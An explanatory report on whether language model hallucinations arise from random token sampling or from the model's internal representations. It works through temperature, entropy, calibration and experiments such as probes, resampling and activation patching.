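# Are language model hallucinations caused by random sampling or by the model's internal representations?

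## How a language model produces an answer, and two accounts of why it can be false

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, each time computing how probable every possible next piece is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also give false answers, called hallucinations, in the same fluent, assured style. Researchers disagree about why hallucinations occur, partly because the model usually chooses each piece by a random draw from its probabilities. One group of explanations treats a false answer as a guess, made when the probabilities are spread over several candidates and the draw lands on a wrong one. Another group places the fault earlier, in the internal numbers from which the model computes those probabilities. If that is right, many false answers would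 stay the same no matter how often the question was asked.

### From the question to the next word

Suppose a user asks a language model, "What is the capital of Australia?" Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, so that the vector at the end of the question reflects "capital" and "Australia" together. A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. A layer's output vector for a token is called that token's hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last position, written h.

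The model turns h into scores with a single multiplication, z = Wh. The matrix W has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and each token's score, its logit, is the product of its row with h. A token gets a high logit when h points in roughly the direction of its row. A function called softmax then converts logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a number that the developer or user sets.

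Everything so far is deterministic. The same weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the same prompt give the same h, logits and probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences that depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Randomness enters only when the software draws one token according to the probabilities. The software appends that token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. Each token it draws becomes part of the input, so an early draw affects the rest of the answer. If it draws "Sydney", for example, the answer may continue with a confident statement about the harbour.

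### Temperature, entropy and calibration

Suppose, for illustration, that only three tokens are in play, with logits of 3 for Canberra, 2 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. The temperature divides these numbers before the softmax:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| Sydney | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| Melbourne | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |
| Entropy | 0.55 bits | 1.03 bits | 1.37 bits |

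A low temperature concentrates probability on the top token and a high one spreads it out, but neither changes the tokens' ranking. Greedy decoding is the limit as temperature approaches zero, where the software always takes the most probable token without a random draw. In this example, it would answer Canberra every time. If the logits of Canberra and Sydney were swapped, greedy decoding would answer Sydney every time, while random sampling at T = 1 would still give Canberra, the correct answer, in about a quarter of attempts.

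The bottom row of the table gives the entropy of each distribution, which measures how spread out it is. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the outcomes, so it is zero if one outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin, and about 1.58 bits if the three cities were equally likely. These probabilities are for individual tokens, not for the complete answers that we judge true or false. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" begin with different tokens, so the entropy of the first token can be high even if every continuation names the same city. Researchers deal with this by computing semantic entropy, which is the entropy over the meanings of several sampled answers.

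Developers can often trim the list of candidates too. The top_k setting keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at T = 1, a top_p of 0.9 would drop Melbourne, because the other two cities already cover 96 percent of the probability. Not every model offers these controls. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top_p and top_k for Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The model also always generates reasoning tokens before its answer. Developers can't use the sampling settings to test whether one of its errors would persist without the random draw.

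Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4 percent. The shortfall is hard to interpret because one wrong answer to a question counts the same as a wrong answer on every attempt, though these are very different faults.

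Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a model gives a hundred answers a probability of 80 percent each and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only sixty are right, it is overconfident by twenty points. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. For example, a model that gives each of ten possible birth dates a probability of 10 percent, and is right one time in ten, is perfectly calibrated. But a well-calibrated model can't make many confident errors, because only about one in a hundred of the answers it gives 99 percent probability can be false. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) now rewards calibrated confidence in its index of what it calls decision models. A right answer scores between 50 and 100 points and a wrong one between 0 and 50, and the model's confidence in its top answer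 affects where in that range the score falls.

### What counts as a hallucination, and how common it is

A hallucination here is a fluent answer, stated as fact, that is false. Many researchers define the word differently, and the definitions vary so widely that they have themselves been audited. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) include content that is factually wrong, logically contradictory or "fabricated without a reliable grounding basis". Experiments often count any wrong answer as a hallucination. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, Van Dijk (2026) marks trivia answers by matching them against reference strings and school mathematics problems by their final number, so a slip in arithmetic counts the same as an invented fact.

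"Confabulation" is even more confusing, because researchers use it in opposite senses. Some mean false answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, while others mean errors that survive every rephrasing of the question. The first sense describes the typical error under the uncertainty account below, and the second describes the typical error under the rival account. Lamba and colleagues borrow the word from psychology only as an analogy. From here on, this report uses it only where a particular author does.

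Wrong guesses are still common in leading models. The best-known statistic comes from AA-Omniscience v1.1, a test of factual recall with 3,000 open-answer questions. Each model answers each question once, without tools, under the rules in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate is therefore not the share of all answers that are false. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate is 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon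 and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon got 58 percent of the questions right, so its 11 percent applies only to the remaining 42 percent, which means it gave false answers to roughly 5 percent of all questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the time, 68 percent, but its net score (correct minus incorrect) was only 46, which implies false answers to about 22 percent of all questions. Knowing more facts evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing at the rest. Because each question runs only once, the figures don't show whether a model would give the same false answer on a second try.

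### The two accounts

On the uncertainty account, a hallucination is a guess worded as a statement. A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, whether or not it ever learned the relevant fact. If a user asks for the birth date of an obscure nineteenth-century surveyor, the answer will almost certainly contain a day, a month and a year, but the probability is spread over many dates. The model samples one, and the sentence reads as smoothly as it would for Napoleon. Asking again produces another date. This account explains how a model can write fluently about something it doesn't know, and it implies that outsiders can look for hallucinations by checking whether samples disagree.

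Van Dijk distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question, which may be ambiguous or have several good answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge and could in principle shrink with more data. Hallucinations mostly involve epistemic uncertainty, as with the surveyor, who had one birth date that the model doesn't know.

In this strong form, the account does not attribute the model's ignorance to the random draw, which only determines which date comes out. Greedy decoding would return the same date every time and it would still be a guess, so an answer that repeats under greedy decoding is no evidence of confidence. On a narrower claim, the draw does cause the error, as when the model gives Canberra a probability of 70.5 percent but the software happens to pick Sydney. Lamba and colleagues list probabilistic token selection among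 the factors that shape errors during generation, alongside ambiguous context and sensitivity to the prompt. Such errors surely happen, but this claim is much narrower than the uncertainty account as a whole, and refuting one does not refute the other.

The representation account places the error before the draw, in steps fixed by the weights and the prompt. If training has tied "Australia" and "capital" to Sydney, h will point towards Sydney's row of W whenever the question comes up. If Sydney has a logit of 9, Canberra 2 and Melbourne 0, Sydney gets 99.9 percent of the probability, and a thousand draws would produce another city about once. The samples agree, the entropy is close to zero, and a lower temperature makes Sydney even more likely. Van Dijk reports recent work according to which hallucinations are "not merely decoding errors" but arise from the model's architecture and learned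 representations. Van Dijk also gives a reason to expect confident hallucinations, which is that developers train language models to continue text fluently, and a fluent falsehood can be a very probable continuation. Methods that treat low probability as the sign of doubt will miss a falsehood of this kind.

This account is true but uninformative if it means only that hallucinations "come from the hidden states", because the hidden state fixes every distribution at a given temperature (z = Wh), including the flat one over the surveyor's birth dates. It becomes informative if it includes the claim that the error is stable across samples, or that an identifiable feature of the internal state produces the error, so that changing the feature would change the answer. The two accounts differ on the shape of the distribution when the answer is false, and on what in the network gave it that shape.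 Both could be right about different errors in the same model.

### Cause, signal and remedy

Much of the argument between the two accounts mixes up what causes a false answer, what signal reveals it and what would remove it. Lamba and colleagues separate these in their survey. They classify work on mechanisms as work on cause, methods that spot an error after it occurs as detection, and repairs as mitigation or prevention. A single example can leave the cause unclear. When GPT-3 was given incomplete clinical prompts, it produced fluent but invented prescriptions, and the survey lists gaps in the data, mismatched training and the way the model generates text as possible reasons.

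Van Dijk's own experiment shows that a signal can help predict whether an answer is correct while revealing little about what causes errors. An attention head, one of the parallel units in the attention step, distributes a total weight of one over the tokens so far. Van Dijk measured how far each head's weights departed from an even spread, which for n tokens equals log n minus the entropy of the weights. With eight tokens, an even spread scores 0 and a head fixed on a single token scores 3 bits. Van Dijk averaged these scores over the answer and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the answer was correct. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.89 to 0.91 across three small open models. This means it ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sample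 was small, at 216 questions.

This result fits either account. The signal comes from inside the network, which seems to support the representation account, but van Dijk interprets it as a measure of the model's uncertainty. When van Dijk removed the fifty most influential heads from the classifier's inputs for one model, the classifier's AUROC on a trivia set rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, so the information is spread over many heads. The language model itself was unchanged, so the test could not show whether any of those heads had produced an error.

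A remedy can also reduce false answers without fixing their cause. A developer can get a model to decline more often, even though it still lacks the missing fact. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience but got 10 percentage points fewer questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon. The effect of greedy decoding depends on the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. It would stop a model that favours Canberra from ever answering Sydney. For the question about the surveyor, it would return the same date every time, probably a false one. It would change almost nothing if Sydney already had 99.9 percent of the probability.

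## What each account predicts and which experiments could tell them apart

Researchers often compare two detectors of false answers. One scores each answer by its entropy, and the other uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from hidden states whether an answer is correct. Even if the probe catches more false answers, that doesn't favor the representation account, because entropy is also a function of the hidden state.

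### Why a better detector does not settle the question

The final hidden state h determines the next-token probabilities at a given temperature, so a detector that reads h can compute their entropy. The best possible detector that reads h must therefore do at least as well as the best possible detector that reads only entropy, whatever causes the errors. The same is true for the semantic entropy of complete answers if the detector can read the hidden states of the whole prompt, because those states and the model's weights determine the probability of every answer.

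Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, write the point as an inequality:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Z is the correct answer, R is the final hidden state, S is the logits of the candidate answers, and Ẑ is the candidate with the highest logit. Each term measures how unsure an ideal observer would still be about Z after seeing R, S or Ẑ. Each step from R to S to Ẑ can lose information about Z but can't add any.

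They also give a counterexample to a common inference from probes. Suppose the correct answer, Z, is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the hidden state records it perfectly. The logit for answer 0 is always 0, and the logit for answer 1 is Z − 2, so it is −2 or −1. The model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state finds the correct answer in every error, but the logit for answer 1 also reveals it. Entropy distinguishes the errors too, since it is 0.58 nats when the model is wrong and 0.37 when it is right. (A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the answer was lost between the hidden state and the output, or what caused the mistake.

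Probes also usually have the advantage of being trained on labelled examples, while entropy is used without any fitting. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) recommends fitting both to the same kind of labels and comparing them on the same questions. If the probe still performs better, reading hidden states is worth the effort for a developer, but the result doesn't establish what causes the errors.

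Some proposals draw on both accounts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty from hidden states by sampling several answers, taking a middle-layer vector from each, and calculating how many distinct directions the vectors effectively span. A value near one means the answers have similar internal representations, and a higher value indicates uncertainty. The researchers also accept that hallucinations can occur at low uncertainty, when the model's knowledge is systematically wrong or out of date. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, argue that models detect uncertainty internally but fail to use it when producing output. If they are right, a false answer reflects both missing knowledge and a fault in how hidden states affect the output.

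### The errors that sampling adds

An easier question is how many errors would remain without random sampling. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a single token sampled at a temperature of 1. On 60 of them, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and two wrong answers 0.2 and 0.1. On the other 40, it gives a wrong answer 0.7, the correct answer 0.2 and another wrong answer 0.1.

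| | Errors under greedy decoding | Expected errors under sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 60 questions, correct answer on top | 0 | 18 |
| 40 questions, wrong answer on top | 40 | 32 |
| All 100 questions | 40 | 50 |

Sampling adds 18 errors in the first group and removes 8 in the second, where it sometimes picks the correct answer by chance. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce the total to about 43 errors, but no temperature could reduce it below 40 in this example. Entropy cannot identify those 40 questions, because all 100 distributions contain the same three probabilities and therefore have the same entropy, about 0.80 nats.

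This split is old in machine learning. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, separates the error of a classifier's most frequent answer, called bias, from how often the classifier departs from that answer, called variance. Variance adds errors where the most frequent answer is right. Where that answer is wrong, variance removes errors only when the classifier switches to the right answer. In the second group, the model departs from its most frequent answer 30 percent of the time, and two thirds of those departures are correct, which gives the 8 lucky answers.

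Domingos meant variation between classifiers trained on different data. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, keep one model fixed and let the sampling and the prompt vary. Their main measure is the share of total error that comes from variance. This share is easy to misread because, as *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out, all of a question's error counts as variance whenever the most common answer is correct, however rare the errors are. By that paper's approximation of the formula, variance makes up 60 percent of the error in the example above, but greedy decoding would remove only a fifth of the errors, cutting the error rate from 50 to 40 percent.

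Average error rates can mislead too, so researchers have to compare greedy decoding and sampling question by question. With 40 questions in the first group and 60 in the second, both methods would give 60 errors. A researcher who compared only the totals might conclude that sampling doesn't matter, although it would add 12 errors and remove 12 others.

Greedy errors don't all fit the representation account either, since some are guesses, like the surveyor's birth date. In longer answers, taking the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable answer. It helps to compare the greedy answer with the most common meaning among many samples.

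### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

High entropy can come from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), from uncertainty that no amount of further data could remove (aleatoric uncertainty), or from both. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no training could improve on a prediction of 50 percent heads. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a Swedish lake. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so doubt about the next word is epistemic. But "Vänern is" can continue in many natural ways, so even a model that knows everything about the lake would have high entropy.

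*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the standard formula for separating the two:

H(y | x) = H(y | x, θ) + I(y; θ)

Here x is the prompt, y the prediction and θ the model's weights. The formula applies to a set of models that training could plausibly have produced. The left side is the entropy of their pooled predictions. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which counts as aleatoric, and the last term measures how much the predictions differ between models, which counts as epistemic. If half the models give Canberra a probability of 1 and the other half give Sydney a probability of 1, each model has zero entropy on its own, so the pooled entropy of 1 bit is all epistemic.

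A chatbot has only one set of weights, and there is no tractable way to estimate the disagreement term for models of this size. Sampling one model repeatedly reveals only that model's own entropy. *Semantic Energy* (2025) therefore states that semantic entropy captures aleatoric uncertainty and misses epistemic uncertainty. I think the label "aleatoric" is misleading for factual questions. If every model in the imagined collection spread its probability evenly over the same ten birth dates for our surveyor, the formula would count all 3.3 bits as aleatoric, even though a single parish record could establish the date. Wang and colleagues use "aleatoric" in yet another sense, to mean the model's own randomness. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too crude for language models.

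Ahdritz and colleagues make up for the missing term by using a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the small model's prediction of the next token is uncertain and the large model's is confident, they count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. The stand-in is imperfect because the large model has some epistemic uncertainty too. They expect most hallucinations to come from sampling tokens under epistemic uncertainty, but accept that false statements in the training data cause others.

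### Six tests

The table sets out what each account predicts in its strong form. A mixture of errors would give results in between.

| Test | Uncertainty account | Representation account |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the temperature | Errors disappear where the right answer leads; a guess among near-equals becomes a fixed guess | Most errors remain, and the leading wrong answer becomes more probable |
| Ask the same question again | Wrong answers vary | The same wrong answer returns |
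| Rephrase the question | Wrong answers change with the wording | The same wrong answer survives, unless the fault depends on the wording |
| Compare right and wrong answers of equal entropy | Hidden states add little | Hidden states still separate them |
| Patch hidden states | Patches matter mainly by making the distribution flatter or sharper | A state from a correct run restores the right answer; unrelated states do not |
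| Control what the model learns | Errors concentrate on facts missing from training | Errors also follow associations that training put there |

Changing the temperature, resampling and rephrasing the question are easy ways to test how stable an error is, but a stable error can have more than one cause. For example, a model might name a country's most famous city whenever it hasn't learned the capital. Asked for the capital of Australia, it would answer Sydney with high confidence at every temperature and under every wording, even though the underlying problem is a missing fact.

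The entropy-matched comparison goes further. Ahdritz and colleagues ran a similar one, although they were predicting a larger model's confidence, not the truth of answers. The entropies of the small and large models are correlated, so a probe on the small model could have succeeded by using only that model's entropy. To rule this out, they trained separate probes on tokens from narrow bands of entropy, for example between 2 and 3, where the correlation is much weaker. A researcher studying hallucinations can do the same with right and wrong answers. In the example of 100 questions, entropy would have an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting the greedy errors, so any higher score from a probe would come from information that entropy doesn't capture.

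Such a result would count against the strictest version of the uncertainty account, which holds that the spread of the distribution is all there is to know, but it wouldn't identify a cause. W has far more rows than h has entries, so one can usually recover h from the full list of logits. The extra information is then also in the logits, but entropy summarises them too coarsely to keep it.

Activation patching tests causes directly, by replacing a hidden state in one run with the state from another. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, samples the same prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 and keeps prompts that produce at least two correct and two false answers. Akarlar then copies states from correct runs into false ones, and the reverse. The design includes three controls for the repairs:

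- A state from a correct run of a different prompt shows whether any correct-looking state would do.
- A state from another false run of the same prompt shows whether any disturbance would do.
- Resampling without a patch shows how often the answer would have come out right anyway.

The controls are careful, but the design has two limits. Runs of the same prompt start from identical states and diverge only after the software draws different tokens. A patch made after that point may carry over the effect of a luckier draw, which would also be consistent with the uncertainty account. The experiment also excludes prompts that always produce the same false answer, because they have no correct run to copy from. The representation account is mainly about errors of that kind.

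Steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to a hidden state, needs similar caution. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that adding a direction can correct a wrong answer even if the unmodified model never uses that direction. They also check how many correct answers the same intervention makes wrong, which counting only the corrected answers would miss.

### How these experiments go wrong

The most common mistake is to select errors for high confidence and then report that entropy misses them. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) defines "stubborn" hallucinations as false predictions that stay stable in the output under small perturbations, and describes entropy as "inherently blind" to high-confidence errors. This is nearly true by definition. Similarly, *Semantic Energy* correctly observes that semantic entropy will rate a wrong answer as reliable if all the samples agree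 on it, but we need to know how often this happens.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are false. It gives 500 answers a probability above 95 percent, and 10 of those are false. A detector that flags everything below that threshold catches 190 of the 200 errors, but it would look useless to someone who studied only the 10 it misses. Those 10 don't show overconfidence, since a calibrated model could get up to 5 percent of such answers wrong. In a fair test, researchers set the threshold in advance and report both the share of all errors above it and the number of correct answers above it.

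Probes can also succeed by learning something other than correctness. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares this to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, without watching the student. A probe might similarly recognise hard questions, obscure topics or unfamiliar names. Kirin therefore compares a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, so that difficulty is equal. Like Akarlar's design, this excludes questions the model always gets wrong, because they have no correct answer to compare. Kirin also keeps all answers to a question together in either the training or the test data, after an earlier paper reported inflated results because related examples had ended up in both.

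Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, hold the problem fixed in another way, by writing pairs of arithmetic problems that differ only in whether an earlier step contains a planted mistake. They score the probe separately on detecting the mistake and on predicting whether it will make the final answer wrong, because a probe can detect mistakes almost perfectly and still fail to predict their effect on the answer.

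Some benchmarks accidentally make hallucinations easy to detect. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that four of six widely used datasets place the answer text in the model's input. They built a control that compares only the wording of the true and false answers, without using the language model. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one of those four datasets, HaluEval, and about 0.5 on the two datasets where models wrote their answers freely. A probe that scores 0.98 on HaluEval may therefore be detecting only differences in wording, not hallucination.

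Answer length causes a related problem because it can affect both a detector's score and whether the answer is labeled false. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) found that controlling for length lowered the AUROC of detectors based on attention patterns by as much as 0.28.

The labels are often wrong. Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, is at least 0.5. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "Canberra, where Parliament has met since 1927", this true answer scores 0.25 on the usual version of ROUGE-L and would count as a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reference faithfulness (the reference supports everything in the answer) from factual correctness (nothing in the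 answer is false). In that study, one person labelled 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Automated methods agreed with the human labels substantially less, and many tended to mark correct answers as hallucinations.

These labeling mistakes favor the representation account. A model often gives a true answer confidently and repeats it across samples. If a faulty label marks that answer as false, it looks like a confident error and is wrongly counted as evidence for that account. Token limits can also produce wrong labels. When Kirin let a model write up to 224 tokens on school mathematics problems, 60.6 percent of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2 percent of the answers that reached a readable result were correct.

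Finally, researchers rarely know what a model has learned. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may never have seen the right answer, may have learned a false one, or may have learned the right one and failed to retrieve it, and the output is the same in each case. If the model answers correctly when the question is reworded, it had the fact in some form, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is missing. The cleanest solution is to teach a model invented facts, such as codes for fictional people, and leave some out. The researcher then knows which answers the model could have learned and which it can only guess. The drawback is that a few thousand invented codes may not be stored the way real facts are, since a model reads real facts in many contexts, alongside contradictions and common mistakes.

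## What changing the temperature and resampling the answer shows

Lowering the temperature often changes error rates little, and many false answers remain under greedy decoding. This suggests that random draws don't cause most hallucinations. Resampling also shows that a single prompt can produce both true and false answers, which average error rates hide.

### Error rates at different temperatures

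Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HalluDial*, gave chat models background facts and a conversation to continue, then used another model to judge the replies. The hallucination rate stayed low and fairly steady at low temperatures, then rose sharply as the temperature increased further.

The softmax function can produce this shape. Suppose the right token's logit is 4 higher than that of the only alternative. The alternative then has a probability of 0.03 percent at T = 0.5, 1.8 percent at T = 1 and 12 percent at T = 2. Over 30 such tokens, the chance of sampling at least one wrong token is about 1 percent at T = 0.5 but 42 percent at T = 1. Many of these errors only change the wording, but some change a name or a date.

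Errors at low temperatures matter more for the two accounts. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models to list facts, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, mostly under greedy decoding. Many prompts demanded 25 items when fewer existed, which forced the models to invent some, but the models still listed false items when the prompt gave no number. In the Pythia family of open models, false items rose from 2.9 per list in small models to 6.2 in larger ones, while repeated items fell. Raising the temperature for Pythia-12B also reduced repetition, but it produced more false items and fewer true ones. The researchers suggest that sampling sometimes skips a true item that greedy decoding would have picked, for example one with a probability of 51 percent.

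Some experiments measure only the harm that sampling does. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) repeats questions that a model has already answered correctly, ten times each at rising temperatures. Accuracy falls for every model and dataset, but it had almost no room to rise because the experiment leaves out the questions a model first gets wrong, where sampling could have helped.

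Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, did not select questions this way and found a less clear-cut pattern. Roig generated documents from a database, so every question had a known answer, and tested 35 open-weight models at four temperatures with eight runs each. Some questions were about things absent from the documents, so any specific answer was invented. At temperature 0 and a context length of 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 invented answers to under 2 percent of these questions and DeepSeek V3 to about 29 percent.

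Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in roughly 60 percent of Roig's comparisons, yet most models invented fewer answers at higher temperatures. Higher temperatures could have this effect if the most probable response was often an invention and the second most probable was an admission of ignorance, because sampling would then sometimes pick the admission. Temperature 0 also produced more endless loops, up to 48 times as many as temperature 1.

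In other tests, temperature hardly affects accuracy. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 69.7 percent of factual questions correctly at temperature 0 and 69.4 percent at 0.5. These averages don't show whether individual answers were stable.

The errors that remain at low temperatures may also be harder to detect. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on trivia answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each temperature. All the detectors worked better on answers generated at higher temperatures. This may be because high temperatures add random errors, which differ more from correct answers than the errors that also occur at low temperatures do.

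Resampling at a fixed temperature tests stability more directly. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) usually drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose answers all fell into one group ranged from 39 percent on a set of ambiguous trivia questions to 99 percent on a set of financial summaries. The 99 percent figure is probably too high, because the grouping relies on overall similarity between texts, and two summaries that differ in a single number could easily count as having the same meaning. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a repeat rate of 68.4 percent among errors selected for high confidence, using a Mistral model at a temperature of 0.7.

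### Why answers can differ at temperature 0

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but users who send the same prompt at temperature 0 still often get different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to how servers combine requests.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up these sums. The logits for one user's prompt therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

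The calculations that a model uses to generate text give identical results when the server repeats exactly the same batch of requests. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. The variation looks random to users because they can't control the batch.

The laboratory tested this by asking a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the laboratory changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical.

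This variation comes from rounding, which shifts the logits very slightly and so can change the greedy choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. Sampling at T = 1, by contrast, picks a token with 20 percent of the probability one time in five, even if the leading token is far ahead. A rounding difference also doesn't indicate whether the answer is true, since both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. One changed token can alter everything after it, so a few near-ties led to 80 different texts.

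Rounding can affect benchmark scores too. Roig ran the same Qwen3 model at temperature 0 on two servers with the same type of hardware, and it invented answers to 24.0 percent of the trick questions on one and 21.6 percent on the other. A difference of a point or two between temperature settings may therefore not be due to temperature.

Software can also make random sampling repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server program that lets users fix the random seed for each request, even at temperatures above 0. With the same seed, the model repeats even a wild guess word for word, so a researcher testing whether an error is stable has to use a fresh seed for each sample.

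### One prompt, twenty answers

Akarlar studied what happens inside a model as random sampling leads it to a true or a false answer. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers, and sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts at a temperature of 0.7. A program labelled completions as correct or hallucinated by searching for certain words, and put the rest in a third category. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct completions and at least two hallucinated ones. For another 13, at least 19 of the 20 completions were hallucinated.

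| Prompt type | Prompts | Both right and wrong | Almost always wrong | Almost always right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up entity | 22 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| False premise | 14 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Factual | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Several facts combined | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Common misconception | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 61 | 27 | 13 | 4 | 17 |

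These figures come from Akarlar's counts for individual prompts, because the rows of the paper's summary table don't add up to its totals.

Twelve of the 13 prompts with stable errors concern things that don't exist, such as the Treaty of Borgovia. They are weaker evidence for the representation account than they seem, because Akarlar counted whether each completion was an invention, but not whether all 20 contained the same invention. A model that gave 20 different purposes for the treaty would still count as almost always wrong, although it would be guessing, as with the surveyor's birth date.

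The factual prompts are more informative. For "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the model correctly answered Naypyidaw three times and gave wrong answers, such as Yangon, the largest city, 17 times. For Kazakhstan, it was right 13 times and wrong four times. Greedy decoding would probably always give the right answer for Kazakhstan and a wrong one for Myanmar.

Akarlar's counts also give a rough estimate of how many errors random sampling added. Of the model's 610 hallucinated completions, only 35 came from prompts where correct completions outnumbered hallucinated ones. Sampling also produced 90 correct completions on prompts where hallucinations were more common. Two prompts were evenly split and fall in neither count. If greedy decoding always gave the more common kind of completion, it would prevent those 35 errors but lose those 90 correct answers. Akarlar chose prompts that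 tend to cause hallucinations, so the balance could be very different for ordinary questions.

The correct and hallucinated runs separated almost immediately. Akarlar measured the gap between their average next-token distributions with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was necessarily zero before the first draw. After the first token, it ranged from 0.12 to 19.25 and exceeded Akarlar's threshold of 0.5 for 23 of the 25 prompts in this analysis. This confirms that the draw separated the runs, but two true answers that began with different words would also separate, because different words would have to follow.

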